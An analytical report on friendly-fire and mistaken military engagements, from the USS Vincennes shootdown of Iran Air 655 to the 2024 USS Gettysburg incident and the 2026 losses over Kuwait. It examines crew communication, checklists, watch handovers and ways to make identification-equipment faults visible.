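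The expansion did not last. In March 2025, American newspapers reported that the Pentagon intended to close both the Center and the policy office responsible for civilian harm. Congress had written the Center into law, so abolishing it would take new legislation, but officials can leave posts empty without asking Congress. By the time of the strike on the school in Minab, only a small part of the specialist staff was left, according to later press reports. The cuts did not cancel the 2023 instruction, so commands still have written duties but few people to carry them out.

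There is too little evidence to say that the cuts to civilian-harm teams caused any particular strike. The teams were new, and nobody has measured how many errors they prevented. A team that works from the same target database as everyone else will repeat the errors in it, and if commanders consult the team only after choosing a weapon, it may only be able to suggest a later hour. But losing such a team removes a source of different data, and the second check may then only repeat a review of the same file.

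### Finding time for the checks

One objection to independent checks is that a crew facing a car bomb has no time for a long discussion. A late strike in Kabul might have let a bomber into the crowd at the airport, where commanders had seen a deadly bombing three days earlier. According to U.S. Central Command's transcript, McKenzie feared that the car could reach the airport boundary within moments.

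Staff can do much of this work weeks before a suspect car appears. They can map aid offices and schools, estimate how many white Corollas a city contains, and list innocent reasons why people carry jugs or shut gates. They can agree that an analyst's report of a child must reach the commander unaltered. They can also appoint the critic, set up a direct line, and decide who may pause a strike and for how long. These preparations require money and staff. Keeping one critic on duty around the clock, or 168 hours a week, takes about five people, allowing for leave and illness.

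During the operation, the checks can run alongside the surveillance. At midday in Kabul, a blind reviewer could have looked at clips while the drones kept following the car. Someone could have searched for the owner of the office while Ahmadi was inside it. The last two minutes were too short for a debate, but one person could have spent them looking only for people in the courtyard. Trees and an overhang restricted the view, so that person might still have missed the children. A direct link to the CIA's analysts would have offered another chance to see them.

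Commanders can sometimes gain time as well. McKenzie said that the Americans had closed the airport gates while the threat was high, which slowed the evacuation but made it harder for a bomber to reach the crowd. Waiting was less dangerous with the gates shut and the car parked behind a wall than it would have been if the car had been approaching a queue. The report that the attack would not come until the next day should have made waiting safer still, provided that the drones could keep the car in sight.

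A crew with 30 seconds to judge a missile track has no time to consult a critic, and a colleague looking at the same screen adds little. Information from a second source has to reach the crew automatically, as the early-warning aircraft's report on the Navy jet should have in 2003. Technicians have to connect and test that source before the watch begins.

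## Checklists, crew communication and training under stress

A crew can have accurate information on its screens and still misreport it to the person making the decision. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes told their captain that an approaching aircraft was descending, while their own system showed it climbing. The captain shot down the aircraft, Iran Air Flight 655, which was an airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died.

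### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz that morning. The Airbus took off at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with Iran's air force. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar with computers that track aircraft and control weapons, recorded the flight on tape. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official American investigation, compared the tapes with the crew's testimony.

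| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles (87 km) away, sending civilian code 6760 | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy"; the identification supervisor looked for it in the airline timetable |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only the civilian code | The supervisor reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
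| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters that an F-14 was closing; one officer called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain held fire at the range where he had planned to shoot; radio warnings continued |
| 10:23 | 16 to 14 miles, 11,230 to 12,000 feet | Reports of falling altitude reached the captain |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The captain fired; the first missile hit at 13,500 feet |

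That evening the ship's report still put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, with a speed of 445 knots. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told the public much the same, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

The military code probably came from another aircraft. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio query that aircraft answer automatically. The supervisor had selected the airliner on the screen, but for almost 90 seconds the equipment stayed set to pick up replies from the area around the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered.

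Nobody has fully explained why the airliner was reported to be descending. The reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped to maintain the ship's picture of the air traffic. Fogarty suggests that the coordinator may have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or read out only ranges, which others took for altitudes. The tapes also contain a possible source for the wrong speed, though it may be a coincidence. The airliner's track number changed early on from 4474 to 4131. At 10:22 an operator briefly called up 4474 and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots.

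### How expectation shaped the reports

Two Navy medical officers, a psychiatrist and a physiologist, examined the crew's testimony and proposed "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation. In scenario fulfilment, a person who is already sure what is happening unconsciously changes or rejects data that do not fit. This resembles confirmation bias, which may lead someone to interpret an ambiguous bag as a bomb. But it goes further, because the coordinator seems to have perceived a climb as a dive.

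The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, Iranian fighters had flown during a naval battle in April, and there had been intelligence warnings of trouble over the 4 July weekend. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the region each week. A crew used to challenging military aircraft could easily assume that the next one was military too.

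They then took neutral facts as signs of hostility. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, but an airline pilot could not be expected to hear the ones on the military frequency. Fogarty thinks the pilot was probably too busy climbing to monitor the civilian distress frequency. The captain also noticed that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre of its air corridor. This was a normal position in a corridor 20 miles wide, but the large screen showed the corridor as a single line, so the aircraft looked off course.

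People on two ships read the aircraft correctly. On the Vincennes, an officer who had just seen it slowly climbing called out "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand in acknowledgement, but nobody settled whether the officer was right. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, crew members identified the aircraft as a regular passenger flight and say they told their tactical officer, who did not recall hearing it. The captain of the Sides also judged the aircraft harmless, but his judgment did not reach the officer who was about to fire, even though the Vincennes had tactical control of the Sides by then.

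The Vincennes's captain learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire, and spent most of that time directing the gun battle. The large screens could not show altitude. The captain's air-warfare adviser had a small console that did, but passed on the reports of a descent without looking at it. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's report, though it is unclear whether they reached that view independently.

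The American reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that one piece of information would have determined the captain's decision, since a fighter at 13,000 feet could still attack. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Crist and Fogarty make the stronger case, because the captain had held fire at 20 miles, and a reported dive makes it much harder to hold fire at 10. All three found the captain's decision reasonable given what he had been told, but they were judging their own armed forces. Iran maintained that the attack was deliberate.

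### The research that followed

The Navy responded with the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. In *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) trace it to the Vincennes's false engagement and to the opposite error a year earlier, when the captain of the frigate USS Stark judged an approaching Iraqi jet harmless and did not engage it. A programme that taught crews only to hold fire would have made errors like the Stark's more likely.

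A commander may have to weigh about a dozen facts for each aircraft, so ten aircraft involve some 120 values, many of which keep changing. Several of these facts, including altitude, are ambiguous on their own. Hutchins and colleagues explain that crews generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more threatening, but find anything in between hard to judge. Flight 655 was in this middle band when the captain fired, so whether it was climbing or descending was more informative than its altitude alone.

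Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, studied how experienced officers made tactical decisions under stress. Officers compared events with patterns they already knew in 87 percent of their exchanges about what was happening, and constructed a new explanation in only 12 percent. They chose their response almost entirely by recognising which standard tactic applied. This is fast and usually works, but an officer who recognises the wrong pattern will confidently choose the wrong response.

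In baseline laboratory tests with realistic coastal scenarios, experienced officers confused tracks 7003 and 7033, remembered descending aircraft as ascending or the reverse, and kept their first assessment of an aircraft regardless of what they learned later. The similar errors on the Vincennes were therefore not unique to its frightened crew.

Researchers built a display to help officers avoid predictable errors. It plotted each aircraft's altitude over time, so officers didn't have to remember it, and listed the evidence for and against the current identification, along with the assumptions behind it. A later version added an arrow for rising or falling altitude. Eight expert teams each ran two simulated missions with the display and two without it, in varying order. With the display, they needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts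 early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers looking at the display 66 percent of the time.

These results are encouraging, but the experiment was small, and it tested the display as a whole, so it cannot show which part helped. The three measures also don't establish that a team would shoot down fewer airliners, since taking more defensive actions mainly protects the ship. Officers disliked a panel of coloured squares that showed how closely an aircraft matched known threats, and the designers removed it. That may have been fortunate, because such a panel draws attention to evidence for an attack.

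### Training a crew before it is frightened

Other experiments in the programme tested training. Cross-training teaches team members one another's jobs, so they can send colleagues what they need without being asked. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1998), in *The Impact of Cross-Training and Workload on Team Functioning*, had 40 three-person teams of Navy recruits perform a simulated radar task under a light or heavy workload. Cross-trained teams coordinated and performed better, especially under the heavy workload.

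In *Adaptive Team Coordination*, Entin and Serfaty (1999) trained naval officers to spot signs of overload in their team and to offer information before being asked. Their teams improved in simulated air-defence missions and outperformed a control group. In one form of the training, the leader also gave short, regular summaries of the situation. These summaries let everyone hear what the leader believes and give anyone who reads the situation differently an obvious moment to speak.

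Another approach prepares people for stress in three stages. Trainees first learn how noise, fear and time pressure are likely to affect them, then practise coping in calm conditions, and finally repeat the task under increasing pressure. *Effects of Preparatory Information on Enhancing Performance Under Stress* (Inzana, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) compared Navy trainees who received the first stage with others who received only general information. Under high stress, those who had received the first stage reported less anxiety and made fewer errors.

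Laboratory stress is much milder than the stress of a gun battle. In one of the programme's team experiments, training changed how well the teams performed, but the level of stress had no conclusive effect. The Vincennes's crew had to work through gunfire, a jammed gun and a turn at 30 knots that threw books and equipment off the desks. These studies give good reason to train crews in teamwork, but they can't show how much of the benefit would remain in a real battle.

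Fogarty recommended live missile exercises in which some target drones fly like airliners and transmit civilian codes near simulated enemies. Crews that fire too readily would do worse in these exercises than in drills where nearly every target is an enemy. The Vincennes had trained near ordinary air traffic in the Philippines, but missed two regional exercises because the Navy sent it to the Gulf early. Fogarty still considered the crew adequately trained.

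Keeping crews in practice is also expensive. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, describe plans to combine the new displays with team training in the programme's final phase. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris present a self-paced computer trainer for use aboard ship, where more of the training had moved because of smaller crews and budgets. Crew members can learn to recognise an airliner's climb alone at a computer, but they need other people to practise interrupting a captain.

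### How a checklist works

A checklist makes a crew perform a few important checks every time, including when they are tired or sure of the answer. It helps prevent skipped steps, which are common after an interruption. It also sets the order of the checks, so the crew can question the target's identity before anyone becomes absorbed in choosing a weapon. It gives junior crew members a reason to speak, because answering a scheduled question is much easier than interrupting a captain.

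Different tasks need different kinds of list. With a read-and-do list, someone reads each step and carries it out before moving to the next. This is slow but suits an unfamiliar job, such as restarting a failed radar. With a challenge-and-response list, the crew first does the work from memory. One person then reads each item aloud, and another looks at the equipment and reports its state. Airline crews use this method before take-off, and it would suit a planned strike. An emergency list is shorter. Crews perform the first few actions immediately from memory, then consult a fuller card when they have time.

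A checklist meant to prevent mistaken engagements has to make the crew check their identification of the aircraft. The crew of the Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter and followed much of the right procedure for a fighter. They warned the aircraft repeatedly, informed headquarters and obtained agreement to fire. A list of the steps for engaging an aircraft would not have prevented their mistake.

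### Six questions before an attack

The following list is an illustration, and no armed force is known to use it in this form. Its only purpose is to stop a mistaken attack.

1. How old is the newest evidence that this target is what we think it is?
2. What innocent explanation fits what we have seen, and how could we test it?
3. Who has just read the most important fact directly from a sensor, and what was the reading?
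4. Is any sensor, radio or identification device faulty, or pointed at something else?
5. When did somebody last look for civilians and friendly forces around the target?
6. Who disagrees, or has seen something that does not fit?

Someone other than the person proposing the attack should read the questions aloud, and the most junior person should be the first to answer the last one. "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, but it should stop the attack until someone finds out, unless waiting would expose people to an immediate threat. In answering the sixth question, the whole crew does a small part of a red team's job.

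Asking the first question might have revealed the bakery at Tabqa. In Kabul, the second could have led someone to ask what ordinary people carry in large containers. On the Vincennes, the third would have sent the air-warfare adviser to the console, the fourth might have exposed the misdirected IFF query, and the sixth would have brought the officer's "possible COMAIR" call back into the discussion.

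At ten seconds a question, the list takes a minute. A strike cell that has followed a car for eight hours can easily spare that, but a ship's crew may not. A shorter version for air defence could have three questions: what is the altitude now and what was it a minute ago, which aircraft sent that code, and does anybody think this is an airliner? If the answers take 15 seconds, an aircraft at 385 knots comes about 1.6 nautical miles closer. The Vincennes's crew could have asked these questions when they first reported the aircraft as an F-14, while it was still more than 30 miles away. Against a sea-skimming missile detected at close range, even three questions may be too many.

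### Evidence from operating theatres

No public trial has tested whether a checklist prevents mistaken attacks. The best evidence comes from surgery, where teams also work under pressure and may hesitate to contradict a senior colleague.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports what happened when eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item checklist. Teams stopped to go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. They introduced themselves by name and role, confirmed the patient and the operation, and discussed what might go wrong. The death rate fell from 1.5 percent among the 3,733 patients treated before the change to 0.8 percent among the 3,955 treated afterwards, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 percent.

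Part of the improvement probably came from fewer omissions, since the share of patients who received all six tracked safety steps rose from 34 to 57 percent. But at one hospital that share was 94 percent before and after the checklist was introduced, and complications still fell from 11.6 to 7 percent. Better communication or some change unrelated to the checklist could explain that drop. The study had no control group, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were interested in safety, although having an observer in the room made no difference to the result.

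A much larger study gave a less hopeful result. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before 101 hospitals adopted checklists with the three months after, covering more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, so the checklists may have had a modest benefit but are unlikely to have halved deaths.

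The two studies differed in how hospitals introduced the list. In the first, researchers visited each hospital, trained the staff and identified weak points beforehand. Ontario's hospitals adopted the list under pressure from the province, with varying amounts of training. They reported that nearly everyone was using it, but somebody could have filled in the form without the team stopping to listen. Ontario's hospitals also started with lower death rates, which left less to improve.

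*Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013) tested 17 operating-room teams in 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest or massive bleeding. Researchers randomly assigned each team to use checklists in half of the scenarios and work from memory in the rest. Teams missed 6 percent of the lifesaving steps with checklists and 23 percent without them, and every team did better with them. The trial measured completed steps, not survival, but random assignment makes it the strongest test of the three.

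The finding that people under pressure forget steps they know should transfer well to targeting. A strike cell can forget to search for the owner of a building just as a surgical team can forget a drug. The size of the benefit from checklists is much less likely to transfer. A surgical team usually knows that the patient's heart has stopped and has to remember the response, whereas a targeting crew often has the response ready but is wrong about the situation. Hospitals also learn within days whether a patient has died, while a force that has killed the wrong person may never find out. A checklist is easy to add to other safeguards, but nobody should count on it to cut false engagements by half.

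### Ticked boxes and false answers

Checklists become less effective with repeated use. A crew that runs the list ten times a day and meets a real reason to stop once in 500 attacks will go about seven weeks between such cases. By then, the crew may be answering by rote. Questions that require a number or a name resist this better than questions that accept "yes". Asking "What is the altitude?" instead of "Altitude checked?" forces someone to look.

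Supervisors can also plant errors during exercises, such as an outdated image or a wrong track number, and record how often crews catch them using the checklist. If crews miss most of the errors, adding a seventh question will probably make matters worse, because long lists take more time and people skim them.

Even a careful crew can complete a checklist using false information. A crew checking whether the school at Minab was in the database would have answered yes. Asking for the date of the evidence gives the crew a better chance of catching such an error, if the record includes that date.

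### Handing over the watch

Crews lose information when one shift replaces another. The outgoing watch may know that a sensor has been unreliable since midnight, or that the label "hostile" on a track was only a guess. If they pass on the label without saying it was a guess, the incoming watch will treat it as fact.

The best evidence again comes from medicine. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals before and after junior doctors learned a standard handover, in which they covered the same topics in the same order and the incoming doctor repeated the main points back. Medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm to patients by 30 percent, and handovers did not become noticeably longer. This was another before-and-after comparison, so other changes may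 have contributed to the improvement.

A targeting watch could use the following order:

1. The outgoing watch lists every faulty or doubtful piece of equipment and what the crew is using instead.
2. For each important target or track, they state the identification, the evidence behind it and the time of that evidence.
3. They name any unresolved objection and the person who raised it.
4. The incoming watch repeats these points back and checks at least one of them against the instruments.
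5. Both watches agree aloud on the moment when responsibility passes.

The first item matters even if the crew has found a temporary fix, because equipment faults can contribute to a shootdown, as they did on the USS Gettysburg in 2024. The outgoing watch should describe a fault precisely, because a remark that the radar "keeps crying wolf" could encourage algorithm aversion in the next operator.

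A handover is also a convenient time for an incoming analyst to do a blind review of the most important target. The two watches need to overlap for this, perhaps by 15 minutes, which costs money and reduces sleep. If an engagement is imminent, the outgoing crew should normally stay until it is over, because people are least sure who is watching what during a handover.

### Forceful backup

The US Navy uses the term "forceful backup" for the duty to challenge a colleague's mistake, including a superior's. The person who sees the error has to keep raising it until the decision-maker has understood it and answered.

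An officer on the Vincennes correctly warned "possible COMAIR" once, and the captain raised his hand, which showed only that he had heard something. At Tenerife in 1977, a flight engineer asked whether another airliner was still on the runway. The captain said it was clear and continued the take-off, and 583 people died in the collision. Airlines have since trained junior crew members to escalate by stating the fact, then the danger, and then a specific action. The Vincennes officer might have said: "Altitude 11,000 and climbing. This looks like an airliner. Recommend we hold fire." Some crews' rules let a colleague take over if the senior person ignores two clear challenges. A ship's crew can't vote on whether to fire, but a commander can require a spoken answer to every such challenge.

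Forcefulness can also be dangerous. The most forceful person on the Vincennes, the coordinator, had the wrong altitude. The coordinator testified to taking "every open shot" on the voice circuit to keep the commanders aware of the aircraft, and was reportedly yelling by the end. Fogarty found that the coordinator saw the officer in charge of the air-warfare consoles as inexperienced and weak, and had taken on a leading role. The circuit was meant for a few senior coordinators, but other crew members had joined it, which made it hard to get information across.

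Crowe recommended that a senior air-warfare officer confirm or correct important reports, especially those that change the picture just as the captain is about to fire. In practice, the officer would look at the console and read out the altitude. Fogarty also recommended that the captain's air-warfare adviser stop serving as a radio operator, because nobody can check a report while relaying messages to headquarters. These changes would let a crew keep giving urgent warnings without treating the most insistent one as proof.

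Commanders determine whether crews use forceful backup in practice. If a commander humiliates the first person who wrongly stops an attack, the next person with doubts will probably stay silent. A commander can thank someone for a mistaken challenge and still correct the reasoning behind it. The duty to speak up also applies when a superior is wrongly holding fire. On the Stark, a crew member who recognised the danger would have needed to insist just as firmly that the ship defend itself.

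## Identification equipment and unnoticed faults

A crew that checks its instruments can still make a mistake if nobody on watch knows that one of them has failed. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Several of the systems that mark friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks, but the people on watch believed they were working.

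### How crews tell whose aircraft it is

The quickest evidence is usually an IFF reply, which comes from a transponder (an automatic radio) on the other aircraft. The direction of the reply gives the aircraft's bearing, and the delay after the query gives its distance. Civilian aircraft reply with a four-digit code and their altitude, which anyone can imitate. Modern military aircraft can also use Mode 5, which encrypts the exchange so that an aircraft without the current key cannot give a valid reply. The ship's computers then have to match each reply to the right radar track.

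Friendly aircraft also regularly broadcast their identity and location, without waiting for a query, over Link 16, a secure radio network that ships and aircraft use to exchange data. Crews combine these two sources with what they observe themselves.

| Source | What it can show | Common ways it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend | The reply is missing, old or attached to the wrong track |
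| Position report over a data link | The aircraft's own account of who and where it is | The network drops out, or the aircraft is not connected to it |
| Flight path | An airliner in its corridor, or a jet on its planned route home | The crew does not know the plan, or the pilot has had to leave the route |
| Radar behaviour | Speed, height and size of echo; the aircraft's own radar signals may reveal its type | A jet descending to land can resemble a missile |
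| Visual sighting | Type and markings | Darkness, cloud or distance; both sides may fly the same type |

IFF and the data link can only identify friends. An enemy aircraft does not give a valid reply, but a harmless one may fail to reply for many ordinary reasons:

- The transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with an expired key.
- The crew turned it off over enemy territory to avoid detection and forgot to turn it back on.
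- The aircraft's own body blocks the antenna during a turn.
- Several stations send queries at once and the replies overlap.
- The ship's equipment fails to receive the reply, display it or match it to the track.
- The aircraft is civilian and has no military transponder.

A missing reply is weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile when the identification equipment is faulty. Suppose one track in ten is hostile, hostile aircraft never give a valid reply and 98 percent of friendly ones do. A silent track then has an 85 percent chance of being hostile. If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, the chance falls to 18 percent. If the equipment is dead, every track is silent and the chance is 10 percent, the same as before anyone sent a query. The screen may look the same in all three cases, so a crew that doesn't know about the fault can't judge how likely a silent track is to be hostile.

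### The shootdown on 22 December 2024

The cruiser Gettysburg was the air-defence commander for the strike group led by the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, but it operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A planned ten-day joint exercise had been cut to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

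The Navy's investigation, as described by Marine Corps Times, shows how the Gettysburg's crew lost track of friendly aircraft that night. The Truman launched strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen at about 5 p.m. on 21 December (times are GMT; it was already 22 December locally when the cruiser fired). The Gettysburg had not helped plan the strikes, and its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. Link 16 went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the Navy had expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, who called superiors to voice concern.

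When the jets were returning, observers on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's system had tagged two friendly aircraft still in the air as "unknown". The watch was changing over, and the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. A radar plane that might have filled the gap had a faulty radar.

At 11:25 p.m. the Gettysburg fired at the first jet, a two-seater that had been refuelling other aircraft. The jet's crew assumed the missile was meant for a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second jet, whose pilot switched on the afterburners to outrun the missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the pilot's estimate that the missile passed "one to two plane lengths behind the aircraft". The Aviationist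 gives the distance as 100 feet (about 30 metres), which is consistent with that estimate. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. Central Command's first statement, carried by Fortune (2024), mentioned only the jet that was shot down.

Also at 11:25, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed blue tracks, which mark friendly aircraft, where the cruiser had reported an enemy missile. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy's code word for suspected friendly fire is "bittersweet", but commanders saw the danger too late to prevent the shootdown. The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

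TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. This is compatible with the five-minute delay if the calls came from aircrews or other stations. The two launches came within about a minute of each other, so an order after two minutes would have been too late to prevent either, but it would still have protected the third aircraft. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports the investigation's view that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. That would have required the admiral's staff to recognise the mistake and contact the cruiser within that minute.

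### Faults the watch did not know about

The cruiser's IFF problems were intermittent, so they were harder to notice than a complete failure. Sailors told investigators that old replies stayed on the screen, that encrypted replies did not appear, and that replies failed to match the tracks the ship shared with other ships' sensors. Some tracks also spiralled. An operator who sees correct replies from a few aircraft has good reason to think the system works, and therefore to suspect an aircraft that shows no reply.

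Early in the deployment, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that connects the Gettysburg's sensors and weapons with those of other ships, according to a Business Insider article reposted by Ubiratã Online. But the failures were not properly communicated up the chain of command, and TWZ reports that the sailors on watch during the shootdown did not know that the IFF was faulty.

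The crew's familiarity with breakdowns may have added to the problem. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account in which the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. That figure is second-hand, but if it is right, a six-hour watch would have averaged nearly three breakdowns. A crew that restarts a system that often may stop thinking a failure is worth reporting at the next handover.

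Published accounts differ on how much the equipment mattered. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but the same article lists the IFF malfunction among the causes of the misidentification. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives the causes as too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, and does not mention equipment. The investigation, as quoted by TWZ, lists the condition of the IFF and Link 16 among its reasons for finding the decision to fire imprudent.

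Investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on people. They found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that crew members relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, an example of automation bias.

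That verdict is fair to the strike group as a whole, since somebody on its staff could see blue tracks, but it is harsher on the operators who had just come on watch. They relied on the system and had no reason to distrust it, because nobody had told them about its faults. Better training would have taught them to ask about faults, but a warning on the screen would have informed even a tired operator who forgot to. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the responsibility for failing to assess the combined risk of poor equipment and limited practice.

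### What the Navy repaired

Navy officials told reporters in December 2025 that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not only the Gettysburg. It came from the way the equipment exchanged data with other parts of the Aegis system. More than 30 of the affected ships had taken part in the fighting. After the shootdown, the Navy worked with its contractors on software fixes and spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. It also started 15 training initiatives, led by its Naval Surface and Mine Warfare Development Center.

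These repairs address the right problem, but nobody outside the Navy can tell how well they work. One official said the fleet was still "on a path" to clearing its backlog of software faults, and another would not say with full confidence that the Navy had dealt with everything. The Navy has not published how often friendly replies went missing before and after the fixes. Officials also have not said whether operators can now see when the IFF is failing, which matters even if failures have become rare.

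### Three jets over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at 7:03 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran. US Central Command confirmed within hours that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks and that all six crew members had survived (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). Congressional Research Service data still listed the jets as friendly-fire losses in September, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). By early December, Central Command had published no findings about the cause.

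The rest comes from anonymous sources or interested parties. Three people familiar with initial reports told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) calls this plausible, because the visible damage to one jet looked more like that from a small air-to-air missile than from a large one fired from the ground.

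In June, Iranian pilots said on state television that their low-level raid on an American base had caused the confusion. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports their claim and notes that the account of a single Kuwaiti fighter was still uncorroborated. The pilots said their raid took place on the second day of the war, but the F-15Es went down on the morning of the third, so the claim needs other evidence to support it.

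If one fighter did shoot down all three F-15Es, a shared cause is much more likely than three separate failures. If each F-15E had an independent 2 percent chance of failing to answer an IFF query, all three would fail together about eight times in a million. The Kuwaiti jet's own equipment may have been faulty, the two air forces may have loaded different codes, the Americans may all have switched off their transponders, or the Kuwaiti pilot may never have sent a query. Each of these would require a different remedy. It is not publicly known whether the F-15Es had their transponders on.

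A former American fighter pilot described the normal procedure in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A pilot first sends an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes back, flies close enough to identify the aircraft by sight. A silent transponder alone is "not a basis to engage". The Gettysburg's crew could not see their targets because they were firing at radar tracks at night. A fighter pilot over Kuwait after sunrise probably could have, and the former pilot thought an F-15E would be hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. If the reports are right, a skipped visual check may explain more of the Kuwait shootdown than faulty electronics do.

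The latest loss is even less clear. An American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" in a preliminary assessment, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. The Pentagon is adopting "incorrect targeting" to replace the term "friendly fire". *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. RMF24's *Pentagon ujawnił przyczyny katastrofy F-16* cites a New York Times report that the leading theory was a mistaken shot during an attempt to intercept an Iranian missile.

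### Making faults visible

Most electronic equipment tests itself, but a self-test may show only that the equipment has power and responds to commands. It would not necessarily reveal that the ship had received a friendly reply but failed to display it on the right track. The Navy's safety engineers recognise this kind of problem, and *Integration and Interoperability Fratricide Safety* describes how their discipline has moved from examining single components to whole collections of linked systems.

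A better test would check whether replies reach the operator's screen. The ship could regularly query aircraft it already knows are friendly, such as its own helicopter or a jet in contact with the carrier's controllers. The software would count how many replies appeared on the correct track and show the result beside the IFF display in green, amber or red.

Such a test can be quick and reliable. Suppose the ship sends 20 test queries a minute, a healthy system displays 98 percent of the replies, and the status turns red when five or more of those 20 replies are missing. If a fault hides half the replies, the status turns red within a minute more than 99 percent of the time. A healthy system would trigger a false warning about once every 18 days. In practice, false warnings would be more frequent because one turning aircraft may miss several queries in a row, so the test should use more than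 one aircraft. When no known friendly aircraft is available, the display should read "not verified" instead of staying green.

The screen should also show the age of every item of data. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second moves 7.5 kilometres in 30 seconds, so an old reply can appear far from the aircraft that sent it and close to something else. The screen could show "friendly reply, 4 seconds ago" and fade the symbol as the reply ages. When the reply expires, the track should change to a label such as "friendly reply lost" rather than "unknown", because an aircraft that gave a valid encrypted reply two minutes ago is much more likely to be friendly than one that has never given one.

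A simple count of aircraft could have helped the Gettysburg's crew even with every radio link down. A carrier's crew knows how many aircraft have launched and how many have landed. If the cruiser's main screen had shown the number still in the air, updated by voice when necessary, the cruiser's crew could not easily have believed that all the aircraft had landed.

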